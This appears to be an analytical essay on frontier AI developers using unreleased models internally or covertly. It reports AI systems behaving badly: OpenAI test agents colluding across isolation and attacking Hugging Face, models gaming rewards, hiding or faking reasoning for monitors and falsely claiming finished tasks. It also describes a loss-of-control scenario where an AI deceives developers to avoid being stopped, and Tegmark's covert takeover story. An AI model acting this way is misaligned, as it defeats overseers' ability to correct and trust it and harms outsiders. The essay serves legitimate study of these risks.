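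The developer's own speed probably won't stay constant either. It might start low while staff learn to manage the copies, then rise as the developer replaces the copies with better models. If the developer worked at 1.5 times normal speed for three months and three times normal speed for the next three, its lead would grow to 10.5 months. If the copies instead found the easy improvements first, and speed fell from 2 to 1.2 times normal after three months, the lead would reach only 6.6 months.

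The developer also cannot be sure of its starting point. If the rival has an unannounced model that puts it two months ahead, *g* is −2. A six-month delay at twice normal speed would put the developer four months ahead of a rival working at normal speed. But a rival with the better model is probably running copies too, and if it is working just as fast, the developer will still be two months behind when the delay ends.

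The formula also counts gains from internal use as gains from delay, although a developer can announce its system and keep running copies of it. If serving customers took enough chips to cut research speed from 2 to 1.7, holding the system back for six months would add only 1.8 months to the lead compared with selling it. Announcing the system without giving anyone access would take almost no extra chips, and the main drawback would be that rivals might react. The case for secrecy then depends on how much an announcement would help rivals or prompt them to move faster.

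### Why a developer might keep the system inside

Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so automating their work is more attractive than automating almost anything a customer does. They expect companies to cut back external deployment for competitive reasons, and think some systems may never be deployed outside the company.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that these incentives will get stronger as AI speeds up research. To release a model publicly, a company has to build classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests), design the product, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model in skills its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. If research is moving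 at five times its normal speed, a company distracted for a month loses five months of normal progress.

Patel also expects releases to become more unpopular. He thinks AI is a year or two from being able to do some white-collar jobs from end to end. Once it can, each new model could threaten another group of workers and provoke the public or the government. Internal work might not provoke the same reaction. The benefits of releasing would also fall, because a company that reached superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first would earn much more in the long run than it could by selling its current models.

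Patel concludes that the gap between companies' internal and public models will widen. Even if companies kept releasing models after the same number of months, each month would contain more progress, and he expects the delay to grow as well. He doesn't welcome this, and wants the law to require a period of public use before a developer can use a model to build its successor.

His argument about incentives is persuasive if AI makes research several times faster, but much weaker if the effect is small. If research runs at 1.2 times normal speed, a six-month delay adds only 1.2 months to the lead, even if rivals don't speed up. That is a small gain for giving up six months of sales of the company's best model, especially as those sales help pay for chips.

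Events in autumn 2026 suggest that revenue still matters a great deal to developers. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. The company's prospectus had warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. But a developer can also earn money from smaller models distilled from its best one, so the need for revenue forces it to sell a good model, but not necessarily its best.

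Google's run of Gemini 4 releases means that customers can leave a developer whose products fall behind. To keep them, the developer only has to match the products its rivals sell, which may be much weaker than its own best internal model. If every leading developer holds back, they all face less pressure to release. One developer can restore that pressure by releasing anyway, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

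A developer that keeps its system internal also gives up feedback from users, who try models on work the staff would not think of and find faults the staff would miss. This is a serious loss for a product meant to help accountants or nurses. It matters less for a system that does AI research, because the company's own researchers use it all day and can tell when it is wrong.

Recent decisions at Anthropic fit Patel's prediction, but safety concerns could also explain them. Freedom Bunker reports that in late November the company paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. From outside, this looks the same as holding models back to gain a lead. But Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*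 reports that Anthropic says it also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. A company trying only to pull ahead would be unlikely to do either. Tech Trenches complains that outsiders can't check the original training date, but the blogger believes some delay took place because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### Model 2

Anthropic has published unusually detailed information about one model it kept for internal use. In a risk report released on August 14, 2026, it disclosed Model 2, which it described as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using both models "heavily" for coding, multi-step tasks, and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains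 and doesn't intend to release.

Model 2 was therefore clearly deployed internally, but it is uncertain whether its launch was delayed. Anthropic also disclosed the model voluntarily, so outsiders learned of a system they couldn't use.

The size of the gap depends on the measure. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives two results from the company's document. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress at the usual rate. The gap was larger on CoBench, a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's staff had solved in their own work. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully substitute for its research staff.

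thezvi guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic didn't train it in many general skills. This is plausible for a model built for internal work. However, the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on CoBench, more than Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had excluded the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. A test on which the newer model does worse may not be precise enough to support fine comparisons. The two results together suggest a modest overall gap and a larger one in AI research, with a good deal of uncertainty about both.

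Most outsiders faced a wider gap than these scores show, since only vetted customers could use Mythos 5. The figures are also old for this field. The risk report covered events up to July 15, but the insiders who told Mills that unreleased models were far more powerful than public ones spoke in November and may have had newer models in mind.

### Proofs from models the public can't use

Unreleased models have also produced mathematics that outsiders can check. When Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he published a four-page note and many files written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. As Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that day, he had no human-readable proof. The machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages.

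Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has added an extra assumption. Hindustan Times wrote that this could take weeks, but it took about a day. Mint reports that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the language and its mathematical library, certified both the statement and the proof. They used several independent checking programs, some of which have been proved unable to accept a false argument.

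This is very strong evidence that the proof is correct, but mathematicians still have to understand it. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider awarding its $1 million prize until at least two years after publication in a suitable outlet.

The proof is weaker evidence about the gap between internal and public models. Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, but he also contributed a great deal himself. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, and found a chain of transformations to replace a technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge credits it with the crucial steps. Finding out how much the unreleased version mattered would require giving a public model the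 same guidance and time.

An unreleased OpenAI model has also helped prove hundreds of results, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. OpenAI published many of them with Lean proofs in October, but warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Several hundred results are harder to attribute to one gifted collaborator than a single proof is.

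The same models may not speed up AI research by a similar amount. Mathematicians can check a proof cheaply by computer, and a model can try thousands of approaches without training anything. Testing an idea for a better AI model often requires an expensive experiment.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

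According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends on Claude's judgment of its own work.

Gains are much larger on some narrow tasks. Anthropic regularly gives its models a program that trains a small AI model and asks them to make the program run faster. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task has a fixed goal and measure of success, which suits a model that can try one change after another.

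Another Anthropic experiment was closer to internal replication. Several Claude agents worked in parallel, sharing findings and designing their own tests, to find out how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured success by how much of a gap was recovered between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, the developer got less from the work than the score suggests, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

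The *a* in the lead formula measures how fast the frontier moves, which none of these figures measure. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for that speed, which is reached when automated research doubles the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to help. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the August report concluded that Anthropic had not reached this threshold. Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its best tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

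thezvi finds it hard to believe that AI is helping so much and yet progress has not doubled. The figures are compatible, though. If people do two-thirds of their work four times as fast and the rest at the old speed, they finish projects exactly twice as fast. If AI helps with a smaller share of the work, or by less than a factor of four, the gain is below two. And if software accounts for only half of AI progress, doubling its pace raises overall progress by half.

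The evidence for Anthropic's conclusion is still thin. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined an earlier version of the claim, from Anthropic's February report, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR accepted the conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate, even though Anthropic had also shared private material, including results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

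In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict the August report, which only covered the period up to mid-July. But he gave the claim as a reason to slow the industry down, and his earlier forecasts have sometimes predicted progress too early. Stix and colleagues quote him saying in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, his own company put the figure for its code at more than 80%.

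Anthropic regards a doubling of research speed as an early warning. According to thezvi, the company is most concerned that automated research could compound until a single year brings the equivalent of a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in scale. The evidence up to mid-July shows nothing close to that. If research speed is below twice normal, a six-month delay adds less than six months to a developer's lead, and even less if its rivals are also using AI.

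The developer in the imagined case has a more capable system, so it can't assume that these figures apply to its own research. It could learn more by running copies for a few weeks and recording how quickly its models improve. Its rival and the government would not have those records and would have to guess how quickly the models were improving.

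## Whether a system judged unsafe to release is safe to use inside

A developer that doubts whether its system is safe can keep it from the public and still use it to build the next one. Whether this solves the problem depends on why the system is unsafe. It would prevent strangers from misusing the system and let the research go on, so it might seem a sensible compromise in the imagined case, where the staff can't agree. Mills reports that some people see keeping frontier AI inside the top companies as a solution.

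### The case for keeping it inside

A developer knows its staff far better than it knows its customers. Suppose one person in a million would use the system to build a weapon. A public service with 500 million users would have about 500 such users, while a company with 3,000 employees would most likely have none. The company can also vet its employees, log what they do and dismiss them.

The developer can also watch the system more closely. It can record everything the copies do without breaking a promise of privacy to customers, and it can cut them off from the internet, which would make a public product much less useful. If something goes wrong, the developer can shut the system down without disrupting anyone else's business. Shutting it down becomes harder as the company comes to depend on it. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so switching it off would stop much of Anthropic's work.

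Monitoring also gets harder as the number of copies grows. If the developer in the imagined case runs 200,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, as in the earlier calculation, the copies would produce about 860 billion tokens a day. If 300 researchers each read for eight hours a day, they would read about one in every 18,000 tokens. The developer would have to leave nearly all of the monitoring to other AI systems.

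Developers also have a safety reason to run a dangerous system internally, since they can't learn to control it without studying it. Outsiders could still get some of the benefit. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes one approach under consideration, in which companies would offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics that lack the model's full capabilities.

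Mythos Preview is the best example of a model that a company held back because people might misuse it, in this case for hacking. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* judged the restriction sensible. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for weeks by then, but their use added little risk of that kind of misuse.

### The subset argument

Patel thinks that a developer has no business using a model to build its successor if it doesn't trust the public with it. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

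1. To let the public use a model safely, a developer has to solve certain problems, such as making the model honest and detecting when it helps someone do serious harm.
2. To trust the model to build its successor, the developer has to solve all of those problems and some harder ones.
3. So a developer that hasn't solved the problems of public use can't trust the model to build its successor.

The conclusion follows, because anyone who has failed at part of a task has failed at the whole. Whether the argument succeeds depends on the second premise, that the problems of public use are a subset of the problems of building a successor.

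Monitors are programs that check what a model is doing. Patel argues that if a developer's monitors can't catch a model helping a customer make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a group of rogue agents tampering with the next model's training data. He considers the second failure worse because the next model will be able to do everything the current one can, and more. He compares keeping the model inside the company to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby.

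He thinks companies should take time to build safeguards before releasing a model, and he accepts that the public version might refuse to do frontier AI research. But he objects to companies using the model for that research in the meantime.

### Misuse and misbehaviour

The dog comparison works if the danger comes from the model itself. But a company may withhold a model that does exactly what it's told, because some customers would tell it to do terrible things. That model is more like a locksmith's tools, which the locksmith can have good reasons to keep from strangers and still use at work.

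AI companies already use some models internally that would be unsafe to release. Stix and colleagues describe "helpful-only" models, which researchers use in experiments and which never refuse a request, however harmful. Such a model is unfit for public use by design, but obeying every request doesn't make it likely to sabotage its developer's research. So the fact that a model is unsafe to release doesn't by itself make it unsafe to use inside the company. A public model must refuse dangerous requests from strangers, but a developer may not need this from a model that takes instructions only from trusted staff.

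Patel's point about monitors is harder to answer, but a monitor that is inadequate for a public release could still be good enough for internal use. Suppose it wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations or tasks. On a public service with 100 million conversations a day, it would raise 100,000 false alarms, too many for people to check. If the developer ran 200,000 copies internally and each finished five tasks a day, the monitor would raise 1,000 false alarms, which 50 employees could check at 20 each.

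Detecting a single case of harmful behavior also helps the developer more when it uses the system only internally. If it catches one copy of its model sabotaging an experiment, it learns something about every copy, because they all share the same weights, whereas blocking one criminal customer does not stop the others. This only helps if the developer acts on the warning, and it might be reluctant to if the copies were doing most of its research.

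On the other hand, a model's own sabotage may be much harder to catch than misuse by outsiders. A model that does AI research might have helped write the company's monitors, while a stranger trying to misuse a public model usually doesn't know how they work. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor that catches 99% of dangerous requests from customers would catch 99% of a capable model's attempts at sabotage.

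A weaker version of Patel's argument still holds. If a developer withholds a model because it lies about its work or ignores limits on what it may do, those faults would be at least as dangerous when the model is building its successor, so the developer would be unwise to use it for that. The argument doesn't apply if the model's only fault is that it would help a criminal who asked.

Releasing the model wouldn't settle whether it was safe to use internally. Fable, the public version of Mythos, has extra safeguards around AI research, so customers can't fully test how the underlying model behaves when it does that work. They can find other faults, such as the model claiming to have finished a task when it hasn't, and Mythos probably shares these. But a model that behaves well in millions of short conversations might still behave badly when it manages a training run for weeks.

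### Dangers that begin before release

Even an obedient model can cause harm from inside a company. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing models shortly before launch, a method AI companies borrowed from other industries, comes too late for some of the risks. Carmakers run crash tests before they sell a car because a car mostly endangers people once someone is driving it, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public before it has any customers.

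METR describes three risks from a system used only inside the company. Thieves might steal the model, employees might misuse it for ideological or practical reasons, and the model might pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

The risk of theft weakens the claim that a developer can easily shut down an internal system. If a company withdraws a model from customers or stops its own staff using it, the risks from those uses end. But someone could still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them. If Anthropic or OpenAI withheld a model because criminals would find it useful, criminals would also want to steal it.

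METR compares such models with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which researchers must secure long before anyone deploys them. The comparison doesn't rule out all internal use, since laboratories work with viruses that nobody would let the public handle. But they do so under strict containment, and a company that lets a withheld model write and run code across its systems is not containing it that strictly.

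The essay recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, securing the weights before building anything more powerful, and disclosing how the company manages these risks. METR still considers tests before launch necessary, but not enough.

Stix and colleagues give reasons to expect a company to put weaker safeguards on the models it uses internally than on those it releases. A company loses customers if its public product behaves badly, but it has less to lose from a fault that only its staff see. Safeguards also tend to make a model less capable, so researchers in a hurry may want fewer of them. And a model that does AI research needs access that no customer would get, including a lot of computing power and perhaps permission to change the code that trains its successors. Stix and colleagues admit that much of this is speculative, because companies disclosed little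 about the permissions their internal systems had.

Their scenario for losing control starts with a system whose broad goal is to improve AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, so its developers give it more freedom. It then meets obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal questions and staff who want to change its goals. Whenever it quietly gets around one, its work goes faster, and training reinforces the habit. Eventually it seeks computing power and influence over its successors as ends in themselves, and deceives its developers so that they don't stop it. By the time they find out, millions of copies may be running throughout the company and its partners, and the developers may not be able to regain control.

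For this to happen, training has to reward breaking rules, the system has to carry that habit into long-term plans, and people have to miss the signs while granting it more access. There is good evidence that training can reward cheating. The evidence for long-term plans was much weaker when the researchers wrote in 2025, and they described the scheming seen so far as "incompetent" and confined to controlled tests. A developer can interrupt the sequence by refusing the system access to its own training code, though the developer would lose some speed.

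The faster research moves, the less time people have to notice problems. Stix and colleagues imagine AI raising yearly gains in efficiency from threefold to ninefold, so that a year of progress takes six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Anthropic may already be close to that speed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated in autumn 2026 that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. However, this estimate doesn't measure efficiency, and it covers only tasks with clear goals.

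### Who checks a secret system

A developer can use a system internally without keeping it secret, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that keeping an internal system secret makes its faults harder to find. He expects that only a few dozen people in a secret project would be responsible for working out whether its AI could be trusted, and that a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

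Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists had to work out whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They correctly concluded that it wouldn't, so a small secret group can get an important question right. But they could calculate the answer from physics they understood, and Kokotajlo points out that nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will acquire in training. He worries that the people in charge of a secret project would have less evidence to argue from, and strong motives to believe they hadn't been reckless.

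Kokotajlo proposes that companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers heavily monitored access to every model still in internal use. Companies would also publish a "safety case", a detailed argument that the system is safe, and let employees criticise it in public. The weights would stay secret. He thinks this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the systems.

More people using a model would quickly find the faults it doesn't try to hide, but thousands of them might have ordinary conversations with it and all miss a fault it was hiding. Outside researchers might still try methods the developer's staff hadn't thought of, and they would have less to lose than the staff if their findings delayed a launch.

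The main objection to openness is that it can make a model less secure. METR concedes this and accepts that hiding a model's existence gives some protection. Giving ten thousand researchers access would also create ten thousand accounts for spies to break into, and competitors could use the model's answers to train their own models.

Kokotajlo accepts that openness has a downside but thinks project leaders will exaggerate it. He expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret American project anyway, just as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. This argument works well when companies only publish test scores and safety arguments. It is weaker when they give researchers access to the model, because a government that already knows the model exists can still gain a great deal from using it. A company could reduce that risk by admitting fewer researchers,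 but the model would then get less scrutiny.

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he expected it to intensify the race. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not they know who is ahead, though he says he isn't confident of this. If he is right, the strongest argument against announcing a system is much weaker.

A developer can also give a few outsiders internal access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. thezvi writes that the companies aren't fully delivering this, partly to protect their intellectual property. Even with full access, a handful of evaluators would provide much less scrutiny than 10,000 researchers, though they could see internal work that an outside researcher with an account could not.

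### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI system can harm other companies even when no customer has access to it. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

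OpenAI was also slow to notice. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI didn't work out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, even though a company can watch its internal systems more closely than its public ones.

The attack is strong evidence for METR's argument that models can cause harm before release, but weaker evidence for the scenario that Stix and colleagues describe. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, a much more limited aim than taking over a company. A hacking test also gives a model tools and reasons to break into systems, which most research wouldn't. Still, AI research relies heavily on scores, and a model that attacks outsiders to learn how it is scored might also cheat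 when its task is to improve a successor's results.

The attack also complicates METR's advice to test models earlier. The harm happened while OpenAI was testing its models, so early testing is safe only if the developer can contain the model during the test.

Other companies have had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all disclosed cases since July in which models under testing did things their developers hadn't planned or had forbidden. Some broke into websites, so far without significant consequences. Since all four competitors reported the same kind of fault, it probably isn't due to one careless team.

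Outsiders may not have heard about every case. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* relays a Reuters report that rogue OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a message board for other agents, and that OpenAI officials kept this quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face attack. If the report is right, critics were judging OpenAI's internal use of its models without knowing about an important incident.

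### What insiders told Axios

The incidents make Mills's Axios article of November 24 easier to believe. Employees and others told her that the two companies' unreleased models had been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of these sources thought researchers could fix this, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

Mills's sources gave two main explanations. The first is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards it for success. As models get more capable, they find more ways to earn the reward without doing what the developer wanted. The second concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which researchers read for signs of trouble. The sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring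 them.

This account matters for the subset argument because it describes misbehaviour by the model. If it is accurate, the companies can't defend internal use on the grounds that their employees aren't criminals. A model that misleads its monitors would be dangerous to anyone who relies on those monitors, and employees using the model to build a successor would rely on them heavily.

But readers can't check the account, because Mills doesn't name her sources or the models they had in mind, and she gives no test results. People familiar with a debate haven't necessarily seen the tests themselves, and two dozen people in two companies may have been repeating the same few stories. Their number makes it unlikely that the worry is made up, but it is weak evidence of how often the models misbehave. Some sources also feared that executives would put profit before safety. That fear is a good reason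 to speak to a journalist, but it could also have led them to stress the worst cases.

In the responses Mills published, neither company denied the account. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. That statement covers what the public gets, but not what employees may do with the models before release. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed internal use directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training and included its own use of its models.

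### Anthropic's hold on general releases

Six days later, Anthropic announced its hold on general releases. The hold lasts until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse and, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, covers some of the company's frontier models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back when something looks wrong.

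The company still uses its new models, but it is trying out a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, staff wait 14 days before using it to make later models more capable. According to Mynavi News, the wait is meant to give human researchers time to examine the model. Work on safety and security can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use.

Anthropic's position is reasonable only if misuse is the main problem. Anthropic says it is holding the model back to prevent misuse, and a company can consistently keep a model from possible criminals while trusting it with research. This answers the subset argument that if the safeguards aren't good enough for the public, 14 days won't make the model fit to help build a successor. But if Anthropic's models also mislead their monitors, as Mills's sources claim, better detection of criminal customers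 wouldn't make the internal work safe.

Amodei writes that he believes Anthropic can build AI safely and that the company would stop if it no longer believed this. thezvi objects that he doesn't explain why he believes it, or how he would find out that he was wrong. Amodei does want outsiders to have more say. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he has called for mandatory risk assessments to cover models that companies use internally.

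The 14-day rule has two weaknesses. First, as Tech Trenches points out, Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt. This can be hard to judge even in good faith, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher. Second, two weeks isn't long. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents, even though the target was another company that had already reported it. A model that was quietly spoiling experiments could easily go unnoticed for longer.

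Patel's rule requires a period of public use before a developer can use a model to improve its successors. Under that rule, Anthropic couldn't use the models it is now withholding for this work until its safeguards against misuse were ready. The delay would be needless if the models were dangerous only in the hands of criminals. But if they were also misleading the people who monitor them, the rule would keep the models away from the work where they could do the most damage, even if Anthropic hadn't noticed the problem.

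## Using the system covertly in the outside world

A developer that keeps its system secret can also use it to affect people who don't know it exists. The system might trade shares, sway an election or break into a rival's computers. The developer could gain money, influence or information without the scrutiny that a product attracts.

### Two tests

A developer deploys a system covertly when the system acts on people outside the company and the developer hides its existence or its actions from them. This excludes a secret model that does only the company's own research, because it doesn't act on outsiders. It also excludes a chatbot that the company sells under its own name, because the company isn't hiding it.

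When an employee acts as a go-between, it can be hard to tell internal use of a secret model from covert use in the outside world. An employee who asks the model to tidy up a letter to a senator is using an office tool. But if the model chooses which senators to approach, writes the arguments and revises them after each reply, the employee is just delivering messages, and the senators are dealing with a system they don't know about.

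Governments also use technology covertly, for example when an intelligence agency spies on a foreign army. Classified government use differs from a developer's covert deployment in who authorises it and who can review it. In a democracy, elected officials are responsible for the agency, and some judges or legislators have clearance to examine what it does. That oversight can work badly, but a company acting on its own authority is not subject to anything comparable.

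A model can also act on outsiders against its developer's wishes, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. That was a loss of control, not a covert deployment, because OpenAI hadn't chosen to attack anyone. But a developer that discovered such an attack and quietly let it continue because the results were useful would be deploying the system covertly from then on.

### Code names, private variants and an experiment on Reddit

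Visitors to the website Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, compare two answers from unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes. Developers can enter models they haven't released. These appear under anonymous labels, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, so a visitor may be talking to a company's next flagship model without knowing it.

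Entering a model anonymously on a site where visitors judge AI models isn't covert deployment, because visitors know what they are judging and that the site hides the names. It would become covert if the developer used the entry to do something visitors hadn't agreed to, such as nudging them towards a political party while they thought they were comparing recipes.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found a different kind of concealment on Arena, where an unstated policy let a few favoured companies test many variants at once and publish only the scores they liked. The paper examined about two million comparisons covering 243 models, and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in a single month before it released Llama 4.

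Publishing only the best score misleads people even if every vote is honest. Suppose all 27 variants were equally good, and luck typically moved each one's score up or down by ten points. The highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena, the company that runs the site, argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias vanishes quickly as new votes come in. That is true of the error caused by luck, as long as people keep voting on the same model. But Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard matched the one customers could use. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the result, which they disclosed.

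Arena has since tightened its rules. Its policy, updated in April 2026, requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test before launch is identical to the one they will release. The private variants misled readers of the rankings but weren't used to act secretly on anyone, so this was selective disclosure.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments from dozens of accounts on r/changemyview (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). On this Reddit forum, people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers wanted to measure how well AI could change people's minds.

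404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments. In some, the AI posed as a rape victim, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, or a worker at a domestic violence shelter. For some replies, a second model read a user's earlier posts and guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics so the first could tailor its argument. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before it appeared and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible.

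The experiment passes both tests, although academics ran it, not a frontier developer. It is good evidence that AI commenters could go undetected for months in a forum with active moderators, but it offers little evidence of how persuasive they were, because the researchers withdrew their preliminary write-up and decided not to publish the results. A developer could work on a far larger scale. At 50 tokens a second, 1,700 copies of a model could each write a 300-token comment in six seconds, though the developer would still need believable accounts to post them from.

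### The Omega Team

The physicist Max Tegmark imagines a much more ambitious covert deployment in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In the story, which also appears in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, a small group called the Omega Team, working inside an AI company, builds Prometheus, a system unusually good at programming other AI systems. The team sets Prometheus to redesign itself on a Friday morning and is using it to make money by nightfall.

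The Omegas start with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks such as transcribing audio. Prometheus can do about half the types of task on offer. For every dollar they spend on rented computers, the Omegas earn more than two, so they double their money every eight hours. They stop at about $1 million a day, because earning more would draw attention.

This first step is vulnerable to competition because it doesn't need a superhuman system. If many people can automate the tasks, they will undercut one another until the pay barely covers the cost of computing. The Omegas make large profits only because nobody else has anything like Prometheus. They also work through thousands of accounts in the names of invented people, so a serious identity check would end the scheme. And $1 million a day is modest for a frontier developer, which can earn money openly by selling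 access to its models.

Next, the Omegas sell animated series online, which bring in $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day within three. To earn this much, Prometheus has to make shows that people prefer to Hollywood's, in every major language and at almost no cost. The Omegas also have to explain where the shows come from, so they invent production companies in places few journalists will visit, such as Yakutsk in Siberia, and hire real screenwriters as decoys. The company runs a disinformation campaign when commentators guess that it has a powerful AI.

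A persistent journalist or tax inspector might still expose the covert use. People today would suspect AI sooner than they would have in 2017, but the suspicion would do less damage, because a studio could admit to using AI without saying whose. As AI-made work becomes common, it also gets easier to hide a highly capable system among ordinary ones.

The Omegas then move into technology. Prometheus writes research reports, and the Omegas pass them to scientists they have hired, pretending that colleagues at other sites wrote them. Within two years the teams are building better computer hardware than any before, which the Omegas keep for Prometheus. Companies they secretly own sell new batteries, solar panels and medicines. For this to work, Prometheus must be able to predict which experiments will succeed, which is much harder than writing software. It can't learn exactly how an untested drug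 will behave in a patient from reading alone. Drug trials and factories also take time, and competitors can learn what the companies have invented from their patents.

In the last step, the Omegas turn to politics. They launch free news channels without adverts, including separate channels for opposing political factions, and spend about two years earning viewers' trust. They then use the channels to promote tax cuts, free trade, open borders and cuts to military spending and government services, all of which weaken states. Prometheus picks promising candidates and helps them win. Eventually an alliance of Omega companies takes over most of what governments used to do.

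This requires persuasion that lasts and withstands competing voices, which is harder than winning an argument in one online thread. Broadcasting rules, campaign finance limits and stubborn voters could all get in the way. Tegmark answers that the Omegas also buy goodwill. In the story, the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4% of the world's income, so the companies can win them over with a small share of their profits. Most voters say, correctly, that their lives are getting better.

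The story's least realistic assumption is that no competitor builds a second Prometheus during the years the plan takes. Frontier developers' leads over their rivals are much shorter, and even the Mechanical Turk scheme would stop making money once a rival could copy it.

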